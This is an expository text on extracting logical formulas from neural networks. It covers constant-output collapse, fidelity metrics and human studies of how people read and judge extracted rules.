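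Blais and Tan prove that for almost every function of n variables, a DNF with any fixed error below one half needs on the order of 2^n/n terms. The earlier counting argument covers formulas of any shape, here with ten variables. Each formula is within 10% of at most about 2^480 functions, so all formulas of up to 70 literals together come within 10% of fewer than one function in ten billion. Even with 25% error allowed, formulas of up to 20 literals approximate fewer than one function in 10^15. So the short, accurate formulas for mushrooms and voting records exist because those tasks are unusually simple, and there is no general reason to expect such formulas for a network.

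Approximation can also change which literals appear. Quine proved that if switching any input on can never change a function's output from yes to no, then some shortest exact DNF for that function contains no negations. Hirahara proves that when such functions are only approximated, a formula with negations can sometimes be reasonably small while every formula without them is exponentially long. This result concerns formulas that are an "and" of "or"s and make errors in only one direction. A short approximation might therefore count "no guarantor" in an applicant's favour, even though the bank it describes never penalises an applicant for having one.

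### Three possible cases

These results hold one distribution fixed, with all rows equally common. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask what happens over all distributions at once. They start with a target function and a collection of simple tests, such as "is this measurement above 5?", and combine the tests into decision trees. The length of a tree is its depth, meaning the largest number of questions it asks about any input. If the collection of tests is simple enough (technically, if it has a finite VC dimension), exactly one of three things is true:

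- For some distribution, no tree can get below a certain error, however deep it is.
- Trees can get as close as anyone likes under every distribution, but no formula gives a depth that is always enough for a given error.
- There is a fixed depth that is enough for every distribution and every level of error.

Their main example is a disc in the plane, where the target is "this point is inside the disc". If the tests can only use the horizontal coordinate, a tree can't separate a point in the disc from one directly above it, so the first case applies. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can surround the disc with a polygon, but the polygon needs more sides as the points crowd closer to the disc's edge, so the second case applies. If there is an empty ring around the disc, a single polygon drawn within the ring separates all the points, so the third case applies.

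Bressan and colleagues prove that for such tests there are no intermediate cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. Their proof needs only a weak guarantee, that under every distribution some tree of depth d does better than coin-flipping by a fixed margin γ. A majority vote of a bounded number of such trees can then make the error arbitrarily small. Attaching the trees end to end turns the vote into a single tree, whose depth depends on d and γ but not on the error. The tests in that tree may still have to change with the distribution and the error.

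The fixed depth can be very large. For tests without a finite VC dimension, the paper gives an explicit limit on the depth,

(d/(2γ²)) × log(1/(2ε)).

With trees of depth 3 that are right 60% of the time, and a target error of 1%, this allows several hundred questions.

For a network with n yes-or-no inputs, the third case always applies, because a tree that tests every input is exact and has depth n. For parity with ten inputs, that tree has depth 10 but contains 1,023 tests. The theorem therefore can't distinguish a network that has a readable formula from one that doesn't. It is more informative for networks whose inputs are measurements, where which case applies depends on the available tests and on whether there is a gap between the two classes.

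Bressan and colleagues extend the result to many other measures of length. A measure qualifies if single tests have length zero, a "not" adds at most one, and joining two formulas with "and" or "or" gives a length at most one more than the sum of their lengths. The number of connectives and the number of literals minus one both qualify. Which of two formulas is shorter can depend on the measure, but if some fixed number of literals is always enough, so is some fixed depth.

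## Formulas that give the same answer for every input

The shortest formulas, "always" and "never", have no literals and are easy to read. One of them can even be the best choice when each literal carries a penalty, as "never" was for the North bank once the penalty passed 27.2 points per literal. But a constant formula doesn't show how the network's output depends on its inputs, and an extraction method can return one even when that output varies.

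### How the inputs drop out

Rounding is one cause of constant formulas. A sigmoid neuron with the sum x1 + 0.5 outputs about 0.62 when x1 is off and 0.82 when it is on. Both values are above 0.5, so the nearest Boolean formula is "always", although x1 changes the output by 0.2. That difference can decide the final answer, for example if the output neuron computes S(10h - 7), where S is the sigmoid function and h is the first neuron's output. The final output is 0.32 when x1 is off and 0.76 when it is on, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the network computes exactly "x1". Substituting "always" for h gives S(3), or 0.95, for every input, so the composed formula is wrong on the half of the truth table where x1 is off.

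A clipped neuron becomes constant when its bias is so low or so high that the inputs can't change its output. Leandro's 2026 procedure can cause this in its last step, which limits every weight to the range from -1 to 1 but leaves the biases unchanged. For example, clip(3·x1 + 3·x2 - 3) computes "x1 and x2" on 0-or-1 inputs. After the last step, it becomes clip(x1 + x2 - 3), which is always 0. The neurons that merge a residual connection with the layer's output can also become constant, because training doesn't force their biases to be -1 or 0.

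Penalties on weights can also remove inputs that matter. Suppose a neuron clip(w·x) should copy an input x that is on in a share p of the examples. Its squared error is p(1 - w)², and a penalty of c per unit of weight adds c·w. The total is lowest at

w = 1 - c/(2p),

or at 0 if that is negative. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the best weight is 0.9, which rounds to 1. Leandro's proximal method multiplies its penalties by ten in the final part of training, and at c = 1 the best weight is 0. If x is on in only 5% of the examples, c = 0.1 is already enough to remove it. (This leaves out the method's second penalty, which can hold a weight that is already close to 1.) Once every weight into the output neuron is 0, only the bias remains.

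Finally, the formula "never", which always outputs 0, may closely match a network that rarely outputs 1. If a method looks for a short formula with few errors, a longer formula would then improve the result little.

### Collapsed networks

Many networks in Leandro's 2026 experiments collapsed in this way. On the truth table of "(x4 implies x6) and (x6 implies x2)", all ten proximal trials ended with a network that always outputs 0. This formula is true on half of the yes-or-no rows, so a shortage of true rows can't be the reason. The method also often produced a constant for "x1 and (x3 implies x6)".

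On five of the six benchmark datasets, the proximal method's accuracy did not vary over ten trials. Leandro concludes that each of these networks gives the same answer for every input and that its accuracy equals the share of the larger class. The class sizes in the MONK test sets provide a way to check this.

- On MONK-2, 290 of the 432 robots are negative, so "never" scores 67.1%, exactly the reported accuracy.
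- On MONK-3, 204 of the 432 are negative, so "never" scores 47.2%, again the reported accuracy. But here the negatives are the smaller class. "Always" would have scored 52.8%.

The networks on MONK-3 therefore collapsed to the worse of the two constants. This can easily happen when the classes are almost equal in size, because the best constant output during training is then close to 0.5 and can round to either 0 or 1.

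Constant formulas explain the Mushroom results less well. Leandro lists the dataset's classes as evenly balanced, so any constant formula would score about 50%, but the proximal networks scored 66.0% in every trial. Either the test set is not evenly balanced, or all ten trials found non-constant formulas with the same accuracy. Identical scores across trials are a good reason to suspect a constant formula, but they do not prove that the formula is constant.

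On Breast Cancer, the uncrystallized Levenberg-Marquardt networks were trained without a sparsity penalty but had the same accuracy as the proximal networks, also with zero spread. They probably gave the same answer for every input too. If so, the proximal penalties can't be the only cause of constant outputs.

Leandro treats MONK-1 as the exception and suggests that the collapse depends on how dense the features are, but all three MONK datasets have the same 17 features. The MONK-1 results also look like a partial collapse, because eight constant networks and two that were about 79% accurate would give roughly the reported mean of 55.8% and standard deviation of 12.5 points.

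A formula that gives the same answer for every input also undermines conclusions about which inputs matter, because an input can have a connection weight of 1 without affecting the output. On Heart Disease, Leandro reports that the number of affected vessels was the only feature that all ten proximal networks selected, and takes this as evidence that the method finds known medical predictors. But those ten networks appear to classify every patient as healthy. If they do, the number of affected vessels never changes a diagnosis.

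### Why closeness scores hide a constant

Leandro's similarity score, exp(-error), never falls below 0.37. If a neuron's average output is m, the constant "never" has an error of m and "always" has an error of 1 - m. One of these errors is at most 0.5, so for every neuron, one of the two constants scores at least exp(-0.5), or about 0.61. A formula that scores 0.6 is therefore less accurate than a constant, even though 0.6 sounds like a rough match.

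The problem is worst for rare answers. Suppose a network flags 50 of 1,000 cases. The table compares four formulas on six scores:

- Fidelity and exp(-error) both depend only on the number of disagreements.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the flagged cases that the formula gets right and the unflagged cases that it gets right.
- F1 is 2a/(2a + d), where a is the number of cases that both flag and d is the number of disagreements.
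- Overlap is a/(a + d), the same as intersection over union.
- Correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of 0s and 1s.

| Formula | Fidelity | exp(-error) | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Always | 5% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | undefined |
| Too broad: all 50, plus 50 others | 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
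| Too narrow: 25 of the 50, no others | 97.5% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The formula "never" has the same fidelity as a formula that catches every flagged case, but the other four scores clearly separate them. Correlation is undefined for a constant formula because calculating it requires dividing by the spread of the outputs, which is zero. A program that reports this as an error, instead of substituting a number, alerts the user to the problem.

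Balanced accuracy exposes constant formulas but can still give high scores to formulas that are too broad. It gives the too-broad formula 0.97, and if the network flagged only one case in 1,000, a formula that flagged all of those cases and an equal number of others would score 0.9995. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this kind of problem. They took the correct description of a neuron, such as "pets", and either removed half of its positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding random ones. A usable score should fall in both cases. In experiments on vision and language models, plain accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of neurons after the deletions and 70% after the additions. Balanced accuracy did so for 99% and 54%, while F1, overlap and correlation each did so for more than 93% in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues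 attribute most of the failures to rare concepts, and they consider passing both tests a minimum requirement that doesn't prove a score is reliable.

F1 and overlap ignore cases where the network and the formula both answer no. They therefore give a low score to a formula that always answers no, but can give a high score to one that always answers yes. If the network answers yes on 95% of cases, the always-yes formula has an F1 of 0.97 and an overlap of 0.95. Swapping yes and no before computing the score reveals the problem, because F1 then drops to 0. Correlation and balanced accuracy treat the two answers alike, so they don't need this step.

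### The constant as a baseline

A simpler safeguard is to count how many fewer errors a formula makes than the better constant formula. For example, the neuron clip(-x1 + x2 - x3 + x4 - x5) outputs 1 when at least four of "not x1", "x2", "not x3", "x4" and "not x5" are true. This happens on six of the 32 rows, so "never", the formula that always outputs 0, has an error of 6/32, or 0.1875. In *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, Leandro gives four candidate formulas for this neuron, with errors of 0.156, 0.094, 0.656 and 0.531. The first has slightly less error than "never", the second has half as much, and the other two have far more.

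The last two numbers are wrong. The third candidate is

x4 and not x5 and (x2 or (not x1 and not x3)).

When x4 is on and x5 is off, the neuron outputs 1 only if at least two of the other three literals are true, and the formula is wrong only when x2 is the only true one of the three. When x4 is off or x5 is on, the formula is always 0, but the neuron outputs 1 on two rows. The formula therefore makes three errors, an error rate of 0.094, not 0.656. Recounting all four gives the following.

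| Candidate | Printed error | Recounted error | Share of the errors of "never" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| not x5 and (x4 or (not x1 and x2 and not x3)) | 0.156 | 5/32 = 0.156 | 17% |
| Second candidate, with the printed biases: never | 0.094 | 6/32 = 0.188 | 0% |
| x4 and not x5 and (x2 or (not x1 and not x3)) | 0.656 | 3/32 = 0.094 | 50% |
| x4 and (x2 or (not x1 and not x3 and not x5)) | 0.531 | 5/32 = 0.156 | 17% |

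Leandro selects the second candidate as a good approximation. With its printed biases, one of its neurons is clip(-x1 - x3), which is always 0, as is everything built on it. The biases add up to -2 when they should add up to 0, so this is probably a misprint. Either of the two natural corrections gives three errors, which matches the printed 0.094.

No candidate is worse than "never", but none is very good. On the exp(-error) scale, "never" scores 0.83 and the best candidate 0.91, so both look like close approximations. The three tied loan formulas have a lower fidelity than the best candidate here (87.5% compared with 90.6%), but they remove a larger share of the errors a constant formula would make. The loan neuron outputs 1 on half its rows, so its formulas remove three quarters of those errors, while the best candidate here removes half. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret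 without the network's share of yes answers on the same inputs.

### When a constant is the right answer

Some neurons really are constant. A ReLU neuron whose sum never rises above 0 is called "dead" because it outputs 0 for every input. The correct formula for it is "never", and removing the neuron doesn't change the network's output.

Briscoe, Rague and colleagues (2021), in *Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions*, simplify networks before extracting formulas by finding neurons with constant output. For each neuron, they add the positive weights to the bias to get the largest possible sum, and the negative weights to the bias to get the smallest. The neuron is always off if the largest sum is below 0 and always on if the smallest is at least 0. This check takes one pass through the weights, and Liu and colleagues' extraction algorithm begins with it too. However,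 the rule as Briscoe and colleagues write it also marks a neuron as off when its largest sum is exactly 0, which can cause errors with whole-number weights. For example, x1 + x2 - 2 means "x1 and x2" under their own threshold, but the rule would mark it as always off.

A constant neuron's contribution can then be added to the biases of the next layer, which may make more neurons constant. This can save a lot of time, because one exact extraction method takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for a neuron with n inputs. If half of a neuron's 40 inputs are constant, the main factor falls from about a million to about a thousand. Working backwards from the output can save even more. In Briscoe and colleagues' example network, the output neuron has a bias of 1 and two positive weights, so it is always on. Working backwards requires examining only three weights, compared with all fifteen when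 working forwards.

Briscoe and colleagues recommend a second, looser test for most uses. It treats a sigmoid neuron as constant if its highest and lowest outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance, which can be as large as 0.5, and replaces the neuron with its output at the average input. For the neuron with sum x1 + 0.5, this gives 0.73 instead of 1 and cuts the squared error by a factor of nine. But in the two-neuron network above, the output neuron would receive 10 × 0.73 - 7 = 0.3 for every input, so the formula would still be "always" instead of "x1". The test limits the error at a single neuron, but even a small error there can remove the only input that affects the network's output.

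Constant formulas are also useful when someone asks whether a network has a particular property. For the loan network, the formula "if the bank grants the loan, the applicant has a guarantor or a job" is true for all eight kinds of applicant, so it is constant. It is also a guarantee that a bank might want to check. This differs from a collapse because the formula states a property of the network's answers, and that property holds for every applicant.

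### Why it is hard to prove that a network is constant

The one-pass test examines each neuron separately, so it can miss neurons that each vary but combine into a constant, as in "D and not D". Liu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

The proof translates 3SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses with up to three literals each, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the question is whether any assignment makes all the clauses true. Each clause becomes one hidden neuron. Plain variables get weight 1, negated variables get weight -1, and the threshold is 1 minus the number of negated variables. The neuron for the example clause is on when x1 - x2 + x3 is at least 0, so it is off only when x1 and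 x3 are off and x2 is on. The output neuron is on only when every hidden neuron is on. The network therefore outputs 1 on some input exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

All the weights in this network are -1, 0 or 1, so crystallization does not remove the difficulty. Every hidden neuron is an "or" and the output neuron is an "and". A person could easily read each neuron and still be unable to tell whether the whole formula is ever true.

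With larger weights, two hidden neurons are enough. Suppose both compute 12·x1 + 17·x2 + 23·x3 + 31·x4, one with a threshold of 52 and the other with 53, and the output neuron is on when the first is on and the second is off. The network then outputs 1 only when the sum is exactly 52, which happens only on the row where x1, x2 and x3 are on and x4 is off. Raising both thresholds by 1 makes the network output 0 on every row, because no combination of these weights adds up to 53. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is another well-known hard problem.

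Deciding whether a network outputs 0 on every input is hard in the worst case, but a single input with output 1 settles the question, and random queries find one quickly unless such inputs are rare. If 10,000 random inputs all give 0, then with 95% confidence the network outputs 1 on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs. This bound may be enough for a summary, but not for a safety guarantee.

Liu and colleagues also give a method that computes the exact probability of an output of 1 when the inputs are independent. It works through the inputs one at a time and stores the probability of reaching each remaining threshold. For two hidden neurons with 40 inputs and thresholds of 1,000, this takes about 40 million table entries, compared with about a trillion rows in the truth table. The method is practical only with few hidden neurons and moderate whole-number weights. The probability of an output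 of 1 is also the error of "never", and one minus it is the error of "always". For the neuron that is on when 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 - 2·x4 is at least 2, the probability is 9/16, so the better constant is "always", with an error of 7/16.

### Trivial formulas that are not constant

A formula whose answer varies with the input can still tell the reader little. In the digit task, one formula for "even" is "zero or two or four or six or eight". It has high fidelity and only five literals, but anyone who knows what "even" means could have written it before the network existed. The baseline test still works here if the baseline is the formula the reader would have guessed, rather than "never". The extracted formula removes none of that baseline's errors. It is useful for confirming that the network follows the definition, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises a two.

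Descriptions of single neurons in image networks often have a similar problem. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) introduced a search for the formula over concepts that best overlaps a neuron's activity. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided a neuron's whole range of activity into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and ran the search on each. In the weakest band, the result was often something like "black or blue or grey". The same few formulas, which La Rosa and colleagues call default labels, appeared for many neurons, and for every band in untrained networks. In a ResNet18 network, 93% of the weakest bands got a default label, and none of the strongest did.

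The overlap score itself favours these labels. Suppose a neuron is active in a share q of all places, a label is true in a share s, and the two are unrelated. Their overlap is then

1/(1/q + 1/s - 1),

which grows as s grows. For a neuron active in 30% of places, an unrelated label that covers 10% of places scores 0.08 and one that covers 90% scores 0.29. So when activity is random, the search picks the broadest label it can build, and with three concepts that tends to be a union of common colours.

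As a result, the least informative formulas get the highest scores. In the experiments of La Rosa and colleagues, the average overlap was 0.27 in the weakest band and 0.09 in the strongest. The average over all five bands was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method, but they note that the two weakest bands raise this average. Running the same search on an untrained network is a good control, because any label that also appears there comes from the images and the search, not from training.

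Part of a formula can be trivial even when the whole is not. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example "cat and not dog". If no place in the images is labelled both cat and dog, "not dog" adds nothing to "cat", and their algorithm discards such combinations. Other cases are harder to notice. Beam search described one neuron as

(ball pit or flower) and not dining room.

A reader would conclude that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so nobody has tested that exception. It does contain flowers in dining rooms, and the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". This formula has the same overlap score as the first because the two differ only on pictures that the dataset lacks. Among the DenseNet neurons for which beam search and the optimal search disagreed, 27% were cases like this one, with equal scores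 but different connections between the concepts.

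## What people can do with a formula

The earlier methods penalise length on the assumption that people struggle to follow long formulas. Experiments test this assumption by giving people several tasks, such as working out a formula's answer for one case, checking that it never gives a wrong answer, or choosing the more convincing of two rules. People do some of these tasks well and others badly, even with formulas of modest size.

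### Working out one answer

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, asked 25 people at MIT 60 questions each. Each question presented a situation and a formula for when a computer agent takes some action, written in English as an indented list. Participants had to say whether the agent would act in that situation. The situations came from highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. The researchers designed some agents to behave foolishly, so participants could not rely on common sense instead of reading the formula.

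Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. DNF had no detectable advantage over an "and" of several "or"s, or over formulas with four levels of nesting. Booth and colleagues had expected it to do best, because many researchers assume that it is the easiest form to read. A formula's size affected how long people took and how confident they felt, but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

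This result covers only formulas that people were willing to read. Booth and colleagues dropped two forms after a pilot, including the row-by-row DNF, because participants would not work through formulas that long. Participants also made only about 110 mistakes in 1,500 answers, too few to reveal a small difference between forms.

Negation may matter more than a formula's shape. Participants answered slightly less accurately when formulas had negated groups, such as "none of" and "not all of" (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence, because the study ran 18 tests of logical form and about one should reach this level by chance. The interviews gave clearer evidence, with 23 of the 25 participants naming "none of" as particularly hard. The five-literal formula for even digits, "none of one, three, five, seven, nine", is short by most counts but uses "none of".

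Layout also affects how well people can use a formula. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave 51 non-experts the same kind of task with credit applications. As Booth and colleagues summarise it, decision tables did better than trees and written rules on a combination of accuracy, speed and confidence. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, much as a truth table does, so it often contains more symbols than the equivalent rules, but readers can find the right row without parsing brackets. Two other studies favoured trees, but they tested experts, and one asked only how understandable the models seemed.

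### The cost of length, and "what if" questions

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much harder lists of rules are to use when they are longer. The participants read rules about which food or medicine suits an imaginary alien. In a typical line, an alien who is calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, wants dairy or vegetables. The lists had two, five or ten lines, and the researchers wrote them by hand to control their structure.

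Each extra line added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so a ten-line list took eight or nine seconds longer than a two-line one. Length had no clear effect on accuracy, though people had been instructed to put accuracy before speed. According to the paper's text, the effect on time is statistically significant only for the food version, but in the tables only the medical version passes the corrected test.

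Participants answered three kinds of question with the same rules: what the alien should get, whether a suggested item would suit it, and whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed. The "what if" questions were the hardest. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering them correctly were between four and five and a half times lower than the odds of correctly predicting what the alien should get. Someone who predicts correctly 95% of the time would therefore get about 80% of the "what if" questions right. Having to read the rules twice doesn't seem to explain all of this difficulty, since two separate judgments at 95% accuracy, with independent mistakes, would give the right comparison about 90% of the time.

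A loan applicant might ask a "what if" question, such as "would you have lent to me if I had no debts?" A test of plain prediction would overestimate how well a clerk with the loan formula could answer it.

Lage and colleagues also varied the number of new concepts, which are conditions that recur in the list and can be named. Each one added about six seconds, far more than an extra line. People took longer when the concept was defined by name and then referred to than when the condition was written out each time, by 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine. The researchers had expected named concepts to be faster.

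That finding is a reason for caution about shortening a formula by naming hidden neurons h1, h2 and so on. It isn't decisive, because each named concept appeared only twice in the rules and the names were new to the participants. A name that replaces a long expression twenty times could easily save more effort than it takes to learn, and Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes saved time. Repeating the same facts in more lines of a fixed-length list had no significant effect.

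The analysis kept 367 of the 900 recruits and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules, rather than typical readers.

### Checking every case

To find out whether its network could ever lend to someone with neither a guarantor nor a job, a bank has to consider every possible applicant. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this kind of checking with 62 people, using signal temporal logic, which adds phrases such as "always between these times" and "at some point" to "and", "or" and "not".

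Participants saw the starting position of a grid-based capture-the-flag game and a formula that restricted how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. The formulas contained 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants scored 45% on average, even though Siu and colleagues paid them for each correct answer. Half of the formulas were valid, so a participant who answered "every plan wins" each time, without reading anything, would have scored 50% on average.

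People usually judged valid formulas correctly but misjudged formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is the worse kind of mistake for someone checking a network, because they approve the formulas that should cause concern.

Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred an English version of the formula to raw symbols or a tree, but no format gave significantly better accuracy.

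Several differences could explain the gap between 45% here and 93% in the study by Booth and colleagues. The logic is harder, there are three possible answers instead of two, and most participants had little training. The task is also different, because working out one answer means going through the formula once, while ruling out every bad case can require a search that is hard even for a computer. Scores were higher in an earlier study, reanalysed by Siu and colleagues, in which people trained in a similar logic matched formulas to single sequences of events. So a formula that people can apply reliably to one applicant may still be a poor tool for proving that the bank's policy is safe. Computers are much better suited to checking the whole policy, and a person can then read any counterexample they find.

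### Learning a rule from examples

Psychologists have spent longer studying a related question, how hard it is to learn a rule without seeing it written down. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. All the possible amoebas appeared on a screen, sorted into members and non-members of a species. After 10 to 20 seconds the screen went blank, and participants had to classify every amoeba from memory.

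Feldman tested 41 types of rule on 215 people. Accuracy fell as the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula rose. People also did better when the smaller group was the one labelled as members, whatever the rule. Together these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. Feldman uses the second factor to account for an old finding that "and" rules are easier to learn than "or" rules. Both "A and B" and "A or B" have two literals, but the first picks out one of the four possible combinations and the second picks out three.

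The most striking evidence comes from six types of rule in a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Each rule divides the eight combinations of three features into four members and four non-members. Type I was easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman gives the rules' lengths as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matches the order of difficulty exactly.

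However, two of these lengths are wrong. Feldman found the formulas with approximate methods, and they missed shorter ones. For type III, Feldman gives

(not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and c),

which has six literals, but "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)" has the same truth table and only four. Type IV is true when at least two of "not a", "not b" and "not c" are true. It is the loan function with different names, so it needs five literals and not six.

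| Type | Order of difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Shortest length if "exclusive or" is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2nd | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | tied 3rd | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | tied 3rd | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | tied 3rd | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | last | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The correct lengths still follow the general trend in difficulty, but they no longer match it exactly. Types II and III have the same length, although people found type II easier, and types III to V have different lengths, although people found them about equally hard. The lengths in the last column fit much worse, since they would make type VI, which is parity, easier than type III. So if an extraction method keeps its formulas short by using "exclusive or", there is reason to doubt that the shortness helps people.

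Other researchers have questioned how far the result extends. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called it important but pointed to its restricted domain. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, switched to minimum description length, the number of symbols needed to describe a category in a suitable code. This measure accounted well for how people learned both regular and irregular categories defined by two dimensions. Later experiments also went beyond the Boolean rules Feldman tested. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reuses 112 rules from a 2016 human study. Of these, 78, such as "same shape as a yellow object", need a richer logic in which literals are no longer the obvious thing to count.

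Feldman's participants also had to discover the rule and remember it, whereas someone with an extracted formula has it written down. The results are most relevant to people who use a formula from memory, or who try to work out a network's policy by watching its decisions.

### Reading, remembering and stating a rule

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding test of whether a written rule helps people. A system passes if its explanation makes people better at new cases than studying the examples alone would. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration, in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a rule about relations from examples, but could apply the definition a program had learned.

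A written rule can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) reports harm when people had too many possible rules to search through and the learned program offered no shortcuts for applying it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that an explanation helps only if following it takes less mental work than solving the problem without it.

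The conjecture gives a useful test for an extracted formula, which is whether using it takes less work than computing the neuron's output directly. An exact method turned the seven-input neuron into a formula with 34 literals. Going through that formula is probably more work than adding up at most seven whole numbers, so a reader might as well keep the neuron. The rule "at least three of the first six" clearly takes less work than the addition.

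Some evidence suggests that rules help mainly while people can see them. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants who had learned with rules did significantly better when they could see the rules than when they could not, on both wine and mushroom data. Those who had learned with weights for each feature did about equally well either way. When neither group could see its explanation, the weights group did better on the wine data. A clinic that posts a formula on the wall may therefore need a different kind of explanation from one that expects staff to memorise it.

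Using a rule and stating it are separate skills as well. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI system's output using visual explanations, and then to describe the system's rule. Among participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the outputs, but only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Among those who saw explanations that were 85% correct, 17 stated the rule, but only 8 of those 17 predicted at least 80% of the outputs. The explanations were chart highlights, not formulas, but the result is a reason not to infer one skill from the other.

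### Why longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, found that people often don't prefer short rules to long ones, as we would expect them to if short rules were simply better for people. The researchers showed online workers pairs of rules from machine learning programs, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. The two rules in a pair were usually about equally accurate. One pair consisted of "if the odour is anise, the mushroom is edible" and a rule with four conditions about gills, stalk, ring and spores.

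Across 1,002 judgments, workers showed no preference for short rules on any of the four topics. On traffic accidents and films, length made no clear difference. On the quality of life in cities and on mushrooms, people preferred longer rules, with rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.37 between length and plausibility. (A correlation of 0 would mean no preference and 1 a perfect one.)

Part of this preference came from misreading "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so an extra condition can seem to make a rule broader. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with entry questions that tested whether workers knew that all the conditions had to hold. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained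 for mushrooms, at 0.28.

So misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, and there are good reasons to want a longer rule. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but it leaves out that elephants are large, grey and heavy. Someone who wants to know what edible mushrooms are like learns more from four conditions than from one. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. In another study they cite, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject, and smaller ones when they did not.

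People did prefer shorter explanations in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), which asked 130 people to compare explanations of a meeting schedule. Most preferred an explanation of length two to one of length three, and the preference for length two was much stronger when the alternative had length four. These participants wanted to know why a meeting was at a certain time. Those who judged mushroom rules had no such question to answer, and they were told in their instructions that they didn't need to check whether the rules were correct.

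Fürnkranz and colleagues call one rule more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their experiments measured only plausibility. They note that a model that always predicts the most common class is very easy to understand but rarely plausible.

A plausible formula can misdescribe a network. If a network uses only smell to classify mushrooms, a rule that also mentions gills and spores may sound more like real knowledge about mushrooms, but it gives a false picture of what the network uses. An accurate rule can also sound absurd. Lage and colleagues recall a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A reader who kept only plausible rules would have rejected the one that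 revealed this dangerous flaw.

### Restating a formula in plain words

Extracted rules often use technical measurements. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), which works with rules from groups of neural networks, warns that doctors and patients might not fully understand these rules and recommends more abstract versions. Language models can now write such versions easily, but a version that reads well may not mean the same thing as the original rule.

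*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied Michie's test to this approach. A program learned logical rules from examples, language models turned the rules into ordinary English, and other language models scored the explanations, sometimes against an expert's text. People then learned either on their own, with the generated explanations, or with short explanations by experts. The generated explanations did "not yet suffice", in the words of the paper's subtitle, to teach people the strategy. Newer models may do better, but a high score from a language model is weak evidence that an explanation teaches people or that it agrees with the rule in every case, because the score measures neither.

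The loan formula shows how easily a restatement can go wrong. The exact version is "(G and J) or (not D and (G or J))". Here are two attempts to put it in plain words:

- "The bank lends to anyone with both a guarantor and a job. People without debts need only one of the two."
- "The bank lends to people who have a guarantor and a job, or who have no debts."

The first is correct. The second is shorter and reads better, but it predicts a loan for someone with no debts, no guarantor and no job, whom the bank would turn down. It is wrong on one row in eight, so it is no more faithful than the three tied formulas, even though its author started from an exact formula.

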